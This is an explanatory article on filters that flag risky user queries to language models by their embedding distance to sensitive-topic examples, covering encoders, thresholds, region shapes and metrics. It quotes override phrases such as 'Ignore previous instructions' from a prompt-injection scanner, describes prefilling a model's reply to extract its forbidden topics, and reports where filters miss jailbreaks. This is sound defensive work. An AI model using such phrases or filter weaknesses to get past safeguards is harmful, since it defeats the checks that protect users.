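# Detecting risky user queries by their distance to sensitive topics in embedding space

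## How a query can be checked before the model answers

A query filter is a program that scores a query, the text a user sends to a language model, and decides, before any answer reaches the user, whether the model should respond. Much of the literature calls the query a prompt. Companies that run chat assistants already train their models to decline dangerous requests, but the models still answer some of them. A filter adds a second barrier that a developer can adjust or replace without changing the model.

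Some filters convert a query into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and measure how close it is to the embeddings of example texts that a developer has collected in advance, such as questions about making weapons or about self-harm. The filter flags the query if it is close enough to these examples. Because texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, this method is meant to catch dangerous questions even when they are worded in new ways.

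Two other kinds of filter can check a query before the model answers. A keyword list flags any query that contains a forbidden word; Fei, Guo and colleagues compiled about 20,000 such words for a filter aimed at schools (*EGS*, 2026). A language-model classifier such as Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues built at Meta (*Llama Guard*, 2023), takes in a written safety policy and the conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Language-model classifiers dominate current practice, according to *Opir* (2026), but they are large. The survey table in *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023 and 12 billion in 2025. Much of the appeal of embedding filters is their speed. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues built a filter on an embedding model of about 33 million parameters and reported that it took 37.6 milliseconds per query,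 against 255 for Llama Guard 2 (*Reflex-Guard*, 2026).

### One query, step by step

Some filters first clean up the text of a query. Reflex-Guard, for instance, searches for passages in Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. It decodes them because an encoded threat would otherwise get much the same embedding as harmless text.

The query then goes to the encoder, the model that turns a text into an embedding. Reflex-Guard's encoder produces 384 numbers for any query, regardless of length. The filter compares those numbers with the embeddings of a reference set, a collection of example texts. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a vector database (a store built for finding nearby vectors quickly) holds the embeddings of known unsafe queries, and the filter blocks a new query if its similarity to one of them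 exceeds a set threshold. For example, if the closest stored query is "How do I get into someone's house without a key?", the similarity is 0.84 and the threshold is 0.60, the filter blocks the new query and the model never answers it.

Reflex-Guard passes the query's embedding to a small classifier that has learned from labelled examples where harmful queries tend to lie in the space. The classifier outputs a probability of harm, and the filter blocks the query if that probability is 0.25 or higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers, including a nearest-neighbour method that uses the labels of the five closest examples. There are many other ways to define a region of the space from examples, but the last step is nearly always to compare a number with a threshold.

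With a single threshold, a developer can only answer or refuse a query, but a second threshold lets them send queries that score between the two for a further check. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with 720 harmful and 250 safe queries to a small language model. Their scores were probabilities from Jev, a model that makes yes-or-no judgements, rather than distances, but the decision rule works for any score. Without a filter, the model answered 527 harmful queries and refused 3 safe ones. Blocking every query that scored 0.5 or more reduced the number of harmful queries answered to 17 but raised the number of safe queries refused to 27. With two thresholds, queries below 0.3 went straight through and those at 0.9 or above were blocked. For the rest, the model wrote an answer and Jev scored it before release. This refused only 10 safe queries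 but let 40 harmful ones be answered, and about 8% of all queries needed the extra check.

Fei and colleagues' classifier instead sends queries in the middle band, those scoring between 0.04 and 0.92, to the model with instructions suited to the topic. A pupil who asks about drugs out of curiosity then gets an explanation of the risks, where a stricter filter would refuse.

### Embeddings and encoders

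This kind of filter works only if texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and an ordinary language model does not ensure this without further training. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each. Averaging those vectors gives one vector for the whole sentence. Before further training, the similarities between these averages correlated with human similarity ratings at about 0.55, below the 0.61 that simpler, older word vectors reached. Reimers and Gurevych then trained the model on pairs of sentences labeled by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, which raised the correlation to 0.75 with the same averaging. Which sentences an encoder places close together therefore depends on the pairs in its training data.

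Computing one embedding per sentence also made large searches practical. BERT had compared two sentences by processing them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs and 65 hours. With separate embeddings, it took about five seconds. A query filter is fast for the same reason. The developer embeds the reference set once, so each new query needs only one run of the encoder and some arithmetic to compare embeddings.

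A filter can also work without a separate encoder by using the hidden states of the language model that will answer the query. These are the vectors the model computes as it processes the text, one for each token at each layer. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of using the last token's state in the last layer to represent the whole query. The last token is chosen because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state depends on the whole query.

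Using the model's hidden states takes almost no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway, but training tunes the final hidden state to predict the next word. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. In one, a chief executive says after a merger that the deal was done, and in the other, a surgeon says of a patient that the procedure was done. Just before the last word, the likely next word is much the same in both sentences, so their hidden states may lie close together even though one is about business and the other about medicine. A sentence encoder is trained to avoid this confusion.

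Hidden states carry a usable signal about harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that classifiers using the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that are flagged.) Such scores may not hold for unfamiliar queries. Wang and colleagues got accuracy above 98% when the test queries came from the same collections as the training queries, but on two unfamiliar collections of harmful queries, none of their detectors caught more than 44%. OpenAI has still used the approach commercially, serving two of its GPT-5.6 models with classifiers on the models' internal activity. These classifiers target sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

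### Cosine similarity and distance

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out.

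Many systems, Reflex-Guard among them, scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity is then just the dot product, and it has a fixed relation to ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Expanding the square of that distance gives

‖u − v‖² = u · u − 2(u · v) + v · v = 1 − 2cos(u, v) + 1 = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

When two vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 × (1 − their dot product). For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which equals 2 × (1 − 0.96). A filter therefore always finds the same nearest example with either measure, and a threshold on one converts exactly into a threshold on the other. This equivalence fails when the vectors have unequal lengths.

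A cosine similarity has to be interpreted relative to the encoder that produced it. Kim and colleagues measured the average similarity of randomly paired queries under eleven encoders. It was 0.09 for one version of Sentence-BERT and 0.72 for ST5-Base, an encoder built on a different model. With Sentence-BERT, a similarity of 0.80 is therefore strong evidence that two queries are related, but with ST5-Base it is barely above the average for random pairs. To compare the encoders fairly, Kim and colleagues subtracted the random-pair average from each cosine and divided by 1 minus that average, which turns 0.80 into 0.78 for Sentence-BERT and 0.29 for ST5-Base.

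*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes learning a "harm direction" at each layer of a model and taking the cosine between that direction and the query's hidden state. The cosine stayed around zero throughout for harmless queries, but for harmful ones it was near zero only through roughly the first eight layers, then rose through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or higher.

### The first vector-database filters

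A filter can be built from just an encoder, a store of vectors and a similarity measure, and developers began publishing such filters in 2023. They wanted to catch prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions, so they stored known attacks. *Rebuff*, by Pienaar and Anver, presented a tool that keeps embeddings of past attacks in a vector database and also uses three other defences. One is a canary word, a secret string placed in the model's instructions. If the string appears in an answer, the tool adds the query to its database so that it can recognise similar ones later.

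Vigil, another open-source tool from that year, also compares queries with stored attacks. Its documentation, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, gives sample output for the query "Ignore previous instructions". The nearest stored attack is the identical sentence, at a distance of about 0.000003, followed by "Ignore earlier instructions" at 0.032, "Ignore prior instructions" at 0.045 and two other variants at 0.071. According to the documentation, the search works only if the query and the stored attacks go through the same encoder. Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, said in Help Net Security's *Vigil* that he meant the tool more as a demonstration of what was possible than for production use.

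Detecting a known attack with one word changed is fairly easy. A sensitive topic covers a much wider range of queries, and ordinary conversation can fall near its boundary, so a filter's error rate matters more.

### Counting the errors

The table below lists ten queries, five risky and five safe. Each has a made-up score representing its cosine similarity to the nearest stored example about burglary.

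| Score | Query | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | How do I break into a house without waking anyone? | risky |
| 0.84 | How can I pick my neighbour's lock while she is away? | risky |
| 0.77 | Which tools will get me through a stranger's window? | risky |
| 0.70 | What should I do after a burglary? | safe |
| 0.62 | How can I tell which families are on holiday, so I can rob them? | risky |
| 0.55 | Which front-door lock is hardest to pick? | safe |
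| 0.48 | Help me talk my way past the doorman and into a stranger's flat. | risky |
| 0.41 | How do alarm systems work? | safe |
| 0.30 | How do I paint a front door? | safe |
| 0.22 | What is the capital of Peru? | safe |

At a threshold of 0.60, the filter flags the top five queries. These include four of the five risky queries, so the detection rate, the share of risky queries flagged, is 80%. The other flagged query is the burglary victim's question, one of the five safe queries, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together.

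To evaluate a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random risky query scores higher than a random safe one. Five risky and five safe queries make 25 pairs. The risky query scores higher in all but three of them: the risky query at 0.62 scored below the safe one at 0.70, and the risky query at 0.48 scored below the safe ones at 0.70 and 0.55. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

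FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of risky queries. With only five risky queries, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.48. Two safe queries now get a flag and FPR@95 is 40%. An AUROC of 0.88 looks respectable, yet a developer who cannot afford to miss anything would have to turn away two safe questions in five. (Half of these ten queries are risky, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic, which makes the filter's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in use.)

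### Subject, request and outcome

All these measures depend on the labels, and "risky" can mean at least three things. A developer may want to find every query on a sensitive subject, whatever the user's intent, or only requests for help doing damage. The developer may instead want to find queries likely to draw a harmful answer from the particular model behind the filter. In the table, the burglary victim asks about the sensitive subject but requests nothing harmful. The question counts as a false alarm only because the labels mark harmful requests.

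A query's risk doesn't always match the risk of its answer. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and gets unsafe advice to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard therefore classifies queries and answers as separate tasks. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, the query "Where can I find people to shoot?" scored 0.78 for harm, but its answer scored 0.01. One of the researchers also read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful queries and found 6 of them safe. These results also depend on the model, which was small. A more capable one might have given more dangerous help or refused more often.

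With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted its safety training from judging whether a user's intentions are good or bad towards keeping the model's output safe. Judging intentions works poorly in biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI argued, because a model can often answer a question safely in general terms even though a detailed answer would help someone do harm.

Distance in embedding space mostly reflects what a text is about. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared leading encoders with a simple baseline that only records which words a text contains. The encoders won by a wide margin on standard classification tasks, but lost most of that advantage on seven datasets that test for implied meaning, the speaker's attitude or social meaning. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to training data that favor matching topics and literal paraphrases, and that include few pairs of texts that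 share a topic but differ in intent.

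## Sensitive topics as regions of embedding space

An embedding filter represents each sensitive topic as a region of embedding space. Developers can't draw this region by hand because the space has hundreds of dimensions, so they define it with a reference set of examples and a rule for which nearby points count as inside.

### Where the examples come from

The simplest example text is a description of the topic. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes unwanted topics in short phrases, such as "violence and violent crimes", and embeds each phrase once. It checks a model's answer rather than the query. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens, adds each one separately to the answer so far, and finds the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the resulting text. A higher similarity lowers the token's chance of selection. If every candidate comes too close to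 some phrase, the method stops and replaces the answer with a refusal. The same comparison could also work on a query. A policy officer can add or remove a topic by editing a line of text, without knowing any machine learning.

A heading-like phrase may not lie close to a request on the same topic, though, because the two are different sorts of text. Labelled queries avoid that mismatch, but someone has to choose the labels. *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how the South Korean search company NAVER chose them for its AI search service. It defines 12 categories in three areas: legal, ethical and "service-sensitive". Some, such as serious crimes and self-harm, would appear on almost any list. Others reflect the concerns of a search company, including requests to predict investment prices, requests that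 the system act like a girlfriend, and trick questions such as when Samsung launched the latest iPhone. Jo and colleagues preferred the word "sensitive" to "unsafe" because ideas of safety vary with the culture and the service.

One classifier consists of a Korean language model with an added linear layer, and only that layer was trained, on 6,761 labelled examples. It classified 87% of 300 test queries correctly. After launch, labellers checked about 50 flagged queries a day. Of 3,692 they reviewed, they could not decide on 746, about one in five. They judged three-quarters of the rest harmful.

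People also disagree about which topic a query belongs to. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, drew up six sensitive domains from earlier research and from reading 200 real queries: politics, economic and financial matters, security and personal safety, health, judicial and legal matters, and moral values and religion. An "other" label took what was left over. Three annotators then labelled 200 queries. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72, and an hour spent discussing the disagreements raised it to 0.82. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

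κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the discussion, it was 0.91 for health but only 0.56 for economic and financial matters, so a region for health would start from much more consistently labeled examples. The lower, first-round scores probably better predict how well new annotators would agree using written guidelines alone. Even these scores mostly measure agreement about which domain a query belongs to. The annotators rarely had to decide whether a query was sensitive, because a language model had already removed those it classified as not sensitive.

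Ceron and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on four large collections of real conversations. About 37% of the queries that sought information fell into one of the six domains. The domains are broad enough that "foods high in protein" counts as health. Developers can use regions this broad to identify where a model should take care, but a filter that refused every query in them would block too many harmless ones to be useful.

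Real examples of rare harms are hard to find, so developers generate synthetic ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on prompts generated from written policies. The prompts include harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble a particular harmful request in topic or wording, and ordinary harmless ones from 17 areas of everyday use. The main difficulty is covering the full range of each harm, because a generator given a broad instruction keeps producing a few typical prompts. The policy therefore has to divide each harm into narrow subcategories. A region built from broad instructions would be dense in a few spots and empty where the less obvious requests lie.

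### Topics that a model refuses

A developer can also start from the topics that an existing model refuses to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds such topics. The program prompts a model about "a sensitive topic" and supplies the opening of the model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues with a list, and the program keeps the first ten items. It drops any item whose embedding is too similar to that of an item it already has. The model then writes six requests about each remaining item and responds to them. If it refuses at least half of them, the program records the item as refused and can use it to start another round.

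Rager and colleagues tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data include refusals on 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of these topics according to the results table, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model for a list of topics it refuses found 28. The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system that direct questions had missed.

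A model's refusals reflect how its company trained it, and not all of them concern dangers. Tulu-3 also learned to decline incomplete requests and questions about its personal preferences. A developer who used either model's refusals as a reference set without sorting through them first would build a filter that also flags queries the model declined for reasons other than danger.

To set a similarity threshold for removing duplicates, Rager and colleagues labelled 154 pairs of terms by hand as duplicate or distinct, but no single threshold worked well. A term could score as more similar to an unrelated phrase at the same level of abstraction than to a more specific phrase on its own topic, so they used a language model to group the final list. This is a problem for embedding regions in general. Regions built from short descriptions, as in DIESEL, are exposed to it because topic names are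 abstract and users' queries are usually specific.

### Four shapes

After embedding the examples, the developer has to define a region from the resulting points. In the table, x is the embedding of a query, c is a prototype (one vector that represents a group of examples, usually their mean) and r is a radius.

| Shape | x is inside when | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | ‖x − c‖ ≤ r | one prototype |
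| Union of balls | ‖x − cⱼ‖ ≤ r for at least one j | several prototypes c₁, …, cₘ |
| Neighbourhoods of all examples | ‖x − eᵢ‖ ≤ r for at least one i | every stored example e₁, …, eₙ |
| Half-space | w · x + b ≥ 0 | a direction w and an offset b, learned from risky and safe examples |

DIESEL represents sensitive topics as a union of balls, each centered on a prototype phrase. The vector-database filters of 2023 used the regions around stored attacks, flagging any query close enough to one. A linear classifier such as logistic regression produces a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Developers can also use Mahalanobis distance to stretch a ball into an ellipsoid that follows the spread of the examples. Any of these shapes can mark out permitted use instead of a risky topic.

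With the third shape, one mislabelled example flags everything around it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, used a variant that reduces this problem. They embedded Arabic prompts with an OpenAI encoder and flagged a prompt if its average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to the five nearest unsafe examples was below 0.45. A single mislabelled example then contributes only a fifth of the average. The rule classified about 85% of prompts correctly on a blind test in which half the prompts were safe. They chose it because their logistic regression, trained on data that were about 80% unsafe, did much worse on the balanced test.

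Balls and half-spaces look very different on paper, since a ball is bounded and a half-space goes on forever. When every embedding has length 1, though, the difference disappears. The link between squared distance and the dot product still holds, except that ‖c‖² stays in the formula because a mean is usually shorter than 1. So x lies in the ball exactly when

c · x ≥ (1 + ‖c‖² − r²) / 2

This is the rule for a half-space, with w = c. Both shapes cut a round cap from the sphere on which the embeddings lie. A prototype centers the cap on the risky examples regardless of where the safe ones are, whereas a linear classifier can shift it away from the safe examples, even if this moves it off the middle of the risky ones.

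### Why one prototype may not be enough

A single named topic may contain several groups of queries. Ceron and colleagues clustered the embeddings of 20,000 queries from each of their domains. Security and personal safety split into themes including cybersecurity, authentication, firearms and data privacy. Model outputs show a similar pattern. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 language models under 15 categories, and their topic modelling produced 131 themes.

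Suppose a developer collects risky prompts about security and embeds them in two dimensions. Half are about how to get a gun without a licence and lie at (0, 0). The other half are about how to break into someone's email and lie at (10, 0). The mean of all the prompts is (5, 0), where there are no examples. If the developer makes this mean the prototype and sets the radius to 3, the filter misses every prompt in the collection, because each is 5 away from the prototype.

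Suppose a user asks for help because he has forgotten the code to his own gun safe. The query is harmless, but it relates to both firearms and passwords, and its embedding is (5, 0). Its distance from the prototype is 0, so the filter flags it. A second user asks for help getting into a colleague's inbox, and the embedding of that query is (10, 1). Its distance is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1, so the filter lets it through. The filter would also miss every prompt the developer collected, since each is at a distance of 5 from the prototype.

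Changing the radius can't fix both errors. A radius of 5.1 catches the second query but still flags the first, which is at the centre and so falls within any radius. Using two prototypes, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), with the same radius of 3 fixes both errors. The harmless query is 5 from each prototype and passes, while the risky query is 1 from the nearer prototype and is flagged.

A linear classifier would have failed here too, for a reason that Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) describe in general terms in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any convex region that contains (0, 0) and (10, 0) must therefore also contain (5, 0). This applies to a single ball and to the half-space that a linear classifier marks off. A union of two balls need not be convex, so it can contain both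 points and leave out (5, 0).

The developer still has to choose the number of prototypes. One option is to use k-means, which splits points into k groups, each around its own mean. The developer can run it for several values of k and keep the value with the best silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used this method with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B to look for themes that its preset harm categories did not capture in scenarios about suicide, psychosis and other crises. It then split each group again in the same way. The paper used the groups for analysis, but their means could serve as prototypes.

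### Does each kind of harm have its own linear boundary?

Half-spaces are easy to fit, and Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tested whether they could separate out different kinds of harm. They took 55 kinds, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each one they trained a probe, which is a linear classifier on a language model's hidden states, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe for harm k computes

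f_k(x) = σ(w_k · x + b_k)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each probe learned from just ten prompts about its own kind of harm and ten harmless ones.

The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues then combined them by taking the highest of the 55 outputs, so a query counted as harmful if any probe flagged it. They tested this on unfamiliar data, with harmful requests from a standard benchmark and school mathematics problems as the safe examples. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a poor result, because harmful requests should be easy to distinguish from mathematics problems.

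The 55 boundaries were also nearly parallel. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the vectors w₁ to w₅₅. Shah and colleagues clustered these vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072.

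The design of the test probably explains much of this. Each probe had to separate one kind of harm only from harmless prompts, not from other kinds of harm, so one general direction from harmless to harmful would work for all 55 probes. The weapons probe can therefore be accurate even if weapons queries don't have their own region. A developer who wants to know which topic a query touches would need to train probes to tell the topics apart.

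It is less clear how much of the signal lies along that general direction. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes still reached about 87%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar removal test but concludes that the harm signal is concentrated in one direction. Shah and colleagues' result may be the weaker one, because many different directions can separate 20 prompts in a space of thousands of dimensions.

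The kind of region that works best may also depend on the model. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared four models on posts about self-harm and control posts. In Gemma, a linear classifier separated the two groups well, but the direction between the group means separated them poorly. The signal was spread thinly over many dimensions. On such a model, a filter that compares a query with group means could fail even though a half-space learned by a linear classifier works.

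### Do human categories form regions?

All of these shapes assume that texts which people put in the same category lie near each other. One reason to expect this is the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts, the sort that most languages have a word for and children learn without much teaching, form convex regions in the mind's space of similarities. Anything between two birds in that space, for example, is probably also a bird. Tětková and colleagues tested for the same property in neural networks. They picked pairs of points that a network assigned to one class and counted how many of ten points along the line between them it also assigned to that class. They found that approximate convexity was common in models of images, sound, movement and text.

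That gives only limited support to topic filters. The test used the network's own predictions as classes, and a linear final layer automatically makes those classes convex at the last step. The categories in a safety policy are also rarely natural concepts. NAVER's category for serious crimes covers assault, burglary, fraud and the drug trade, and combining convex regions can produce one that isn't convex.

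For safety categories in particular, Kim and colleagues introduced a direct measure in 2024, categorical purity. Take a prompt p in category C and find the k other prompts in the dataset with the highest cosine similarity to it. The share of those k that also belong to C is the prompt's score. The purity of the category is the average score over its prompts:

CP(C, k) = (1 / |C|) × Σ (neighbours of p that belong to C) / k, summed over every p in C

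If on average seven of a privacy prompt's ten nearest neighbours are also about privacy, the purity of that category is 0.7.

Kim and colleagues set k to 10 and tested their eleven encoders on 939 unsafe prompts in 12 categories. Requests for personal information and prompts about stereotypes had high purity with nearly all the encoders. Disinformation and hate speech had low purity. The disinformation prompts included a request to spread a rumour about 5G and COVID-19 and a request to post the same comment on thousands of websites, which have little in common except that the same policy forbids them. Encoders that did well on general tests did not always produce high purity. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, among the best encoders of its time, had lower average purity than ST5-Base, a much older and smaller model.

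A category with high purity may still need more than one prototype. Its prompts could form five tight clumps far apart, and each prompt's ten nearest neighbours would still come from its own clump. The dataset also contained only unsafe prompts, so the scores don't show how many safe queries lie in the same regions.

Less direct evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion for broad categories. AlDahoul and Zaki trained a logistic regression to sort Arabic prompts into seven categories, using embeddings from text-embedding-3-large, which had done poorly on purity. F1 was 0.98 for adult content, 0.89 for fraud, 0.88 for hate speech, 0.85 for self-harm, 0.83 for harassment, 0.77 for bullying and 0.74 for harm to others. AlDahoul and Zaki attribute the last score to the category's breadth, since bullying, harassment and fraud also harm others. Overall accuracy was 86% on the development data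 and 74% on the blind test.

Hate speech did much better here than its low purity in 2024 would suggest, but the language, data and task were all different. A classifier that learns from labels can give more weight to the few dimensions that distinguish a category, whereas nearest neighbours depend on all the dimensions at once. General benchmarks show a similar gap for newer encoders. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 90.1 on eight classification tasks, where a method can learn from labels, but 65.9 on nine clustering tasks, which group texts by distance alone. The much smaller EmbeddingGemma-300M scored 86.5 and 59.3. The two sets of tasks use different texts, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, measuring plain distance to a few prototypes is closer to the clustering tasks, so a developer who relies on it has good reason to check each category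 separately and split the broad ones.

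## Measuring the distance from a query to a region

Most filters use one of four measures of how far a new query lies from the reference set. In the formulas, x is the embedding of the query, e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the reference examples, and μ is the mean of those reference embeddings. S is their covariance matrix, which shows how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

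| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | ‖x − μ‖ |
| Distance to the nearest example | the smallest ‖x − eᵢ‖ |
| Average distance to the k nearest | (1/k) × the sum of the k smallest ‖x − eᵢ‖ |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)) |

A filter that uses cosine similarity replaces ‖x − eᵢ‖ with 1 − cosine, so the nearest example is the one with the highest cosine.

### Four measures on one small region

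Suppose a developer stores four questions about burglary, and each embedding has only two numbers. The first number depends on the kind of building, the second on what the user wants to do there. (Real dimensions seldom have such clear meanings.) The examples lie at (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), so their mean is (0, 0). They vary a lot in the kind of building, with a variance of 4, and little in purpose, with a variance of 0.25. The measures give these distances for three new queries:

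| Measure | Query at (2, 0) | Query at (0, 2) | Query at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest example | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Average distance to the 3 nearest | 1.68 | 2.73 | 2.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Distance to the mean gives the first two queries the same score, although (2, 0) is between two stored examples and (0, 2) is far from all four. It also puts (0, 0) at the centre of the region, where there are no examples. This is why a single prototype flagged the man who had forgotten the code to his gun safe. But the method takes only one comparison, and one mislabelled example among thousands hardly moves the mean.

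Distance to the nearest example separates (2, 0) from the other two queries and can follow a region of any shape. However, the score depends on a single example, which may be mislabelled or odd. Adding examples to the reference set can reduce this distance but never increase it, so at a fixed cutoff, a growing reference set flags more risky queries and more safe ones.

Averaging the distances to several neighbours, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with five, reduces the effect of a bad example. But the number of neighbours, k, has to suit the data. The query at (2, 0) has two close neighbours, and including the third, which is about 4 away, more than triples its score. If k is too large, a query in a part of the topic with only a few examples will look far from the topic. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), which applies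 the measure to software code, tries eight values of k from 1 to 100. It uses neighbours because different kinds of vulnerable code lie in separate parts of the space, much as different requests within one sensitive topic do.

### A multilingual filter built on the nearest example

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, applied the nearest-example measure to jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They tested whether a reference set in English could catch attacks in other languages. An encoder trained on many languages should place a sentence near its translation, so the filter would need no translation step or training.

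They started with 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public collection and removed duplicates, fragments and malformed text. They kept a prompt only if at least one of two safety classifiers also judged it unsafe. The remaining 13,811 prompts formed the "codebook". For each new query, the filter computes

s(x) = the highest cosine between x and any codebook embedding

and blocks the query if s(x) reaches a cutoff. The main encoder, BGE-M3, produces 1,024 numbers per text. Alanova and colleagues translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, each with two translation systems, and left any translation errors in place.

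The table shows the detection rate when the cutoff allows about 1% false alarms.

| Test collection | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| A second prompt-injection collection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, 200 varied prompts | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, many kinds of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

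Translation hurt detection somewhat, but the choice of collection mattered far more. In English, AUROC was 0.99 on the second collection and 0.62 on Aegis. Alanova and colleagues attribute the high scores on the second collection to attacks that follow standard templates, which stay close to the codebook even after translation. Aegis contains a much wider mix of harmful requests, and the filter did little better on it than flagging 1% of prompts at random. Variety is a harder explanation to apply to the poor result on the codebook's own source, since the stored and test prompts came from the same place. The safe prompts in that source must often lie close to stored attacks.

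The paper also measures how many successful attacks the filter prevents, using three language models. The average reduction was 96% on the codebook's own source and 50%, 44% and 19% on the other three collections. The 96% is much higher than the detection rate of about a quarter. A looser cutoff can produce such a large reduction, but it also flags more safe prompts. In the experiment on codebook size, the full codebook flagged 98% of unsafe English prompts from the codebook's own source and 80% of the safe ones.

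That experiment also shows the one-way property. With a random quarter of the codebook, the filter flagged 95% of the unsafe prompts and 63% of the safe ones. Adding the other three-quarters raised detection by three points and false alarms by 17. On the second collection, the same enlargement was well worthwhile, because detection rose from 82% to 94% while false alarms rose only from 0.7% to 1.8%. A developer can't tell in advance which of these will happen and has to measure both rates after adding examples.

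### Why a cutoff does not carry over to another encoder

Alanova and colleagues also tested two other encoders. On the English prompts of the second collection, the cutoff for 1% false alarms was 0.679 with BGE-M3, 0.721 with jina-embeddings-v3 and 0.874 with multilingual-e5-large. All three detected between 92% and 95% of the attacks, though their scores were on very different scales. A developer who switched from BGE-M3 to multilingual-e5-large and kept the old cutoff would block almost all safe prompts. On Aegis, even a cutoff of 0.80 flagged 98% of them with that encoder.

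Much of the difference comes from anisotropy, the tendency of some encoders to give all texts similar directions. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, so their texts appear nearly identical. But if the first number is close to 10 for every text, it doesn't help distinguish them. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

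Anisotropy explains the gap that Kim and colleagues found between the mean cosines of random pairs, 0.092 for Sentence-BERT and 0.721 for ST5-Base. Written as a formula, their correction, which turned a raw cosine of 0.80 into 0.78 for the first encoder and 0.29 for the second, is

normalised cosine = (cosine − mean) / (1 − mean)

After normalisation, a random pair scores about 0 on average, and identical texts still score 1. A developer can invert the formula to convert a normalised cutoff into a raw cosine. For example, a normalised cutoff of 0.60 corresponds to a raw cosine of 0.64 with Sentence-BERT and 0.89 with ST5-Base.

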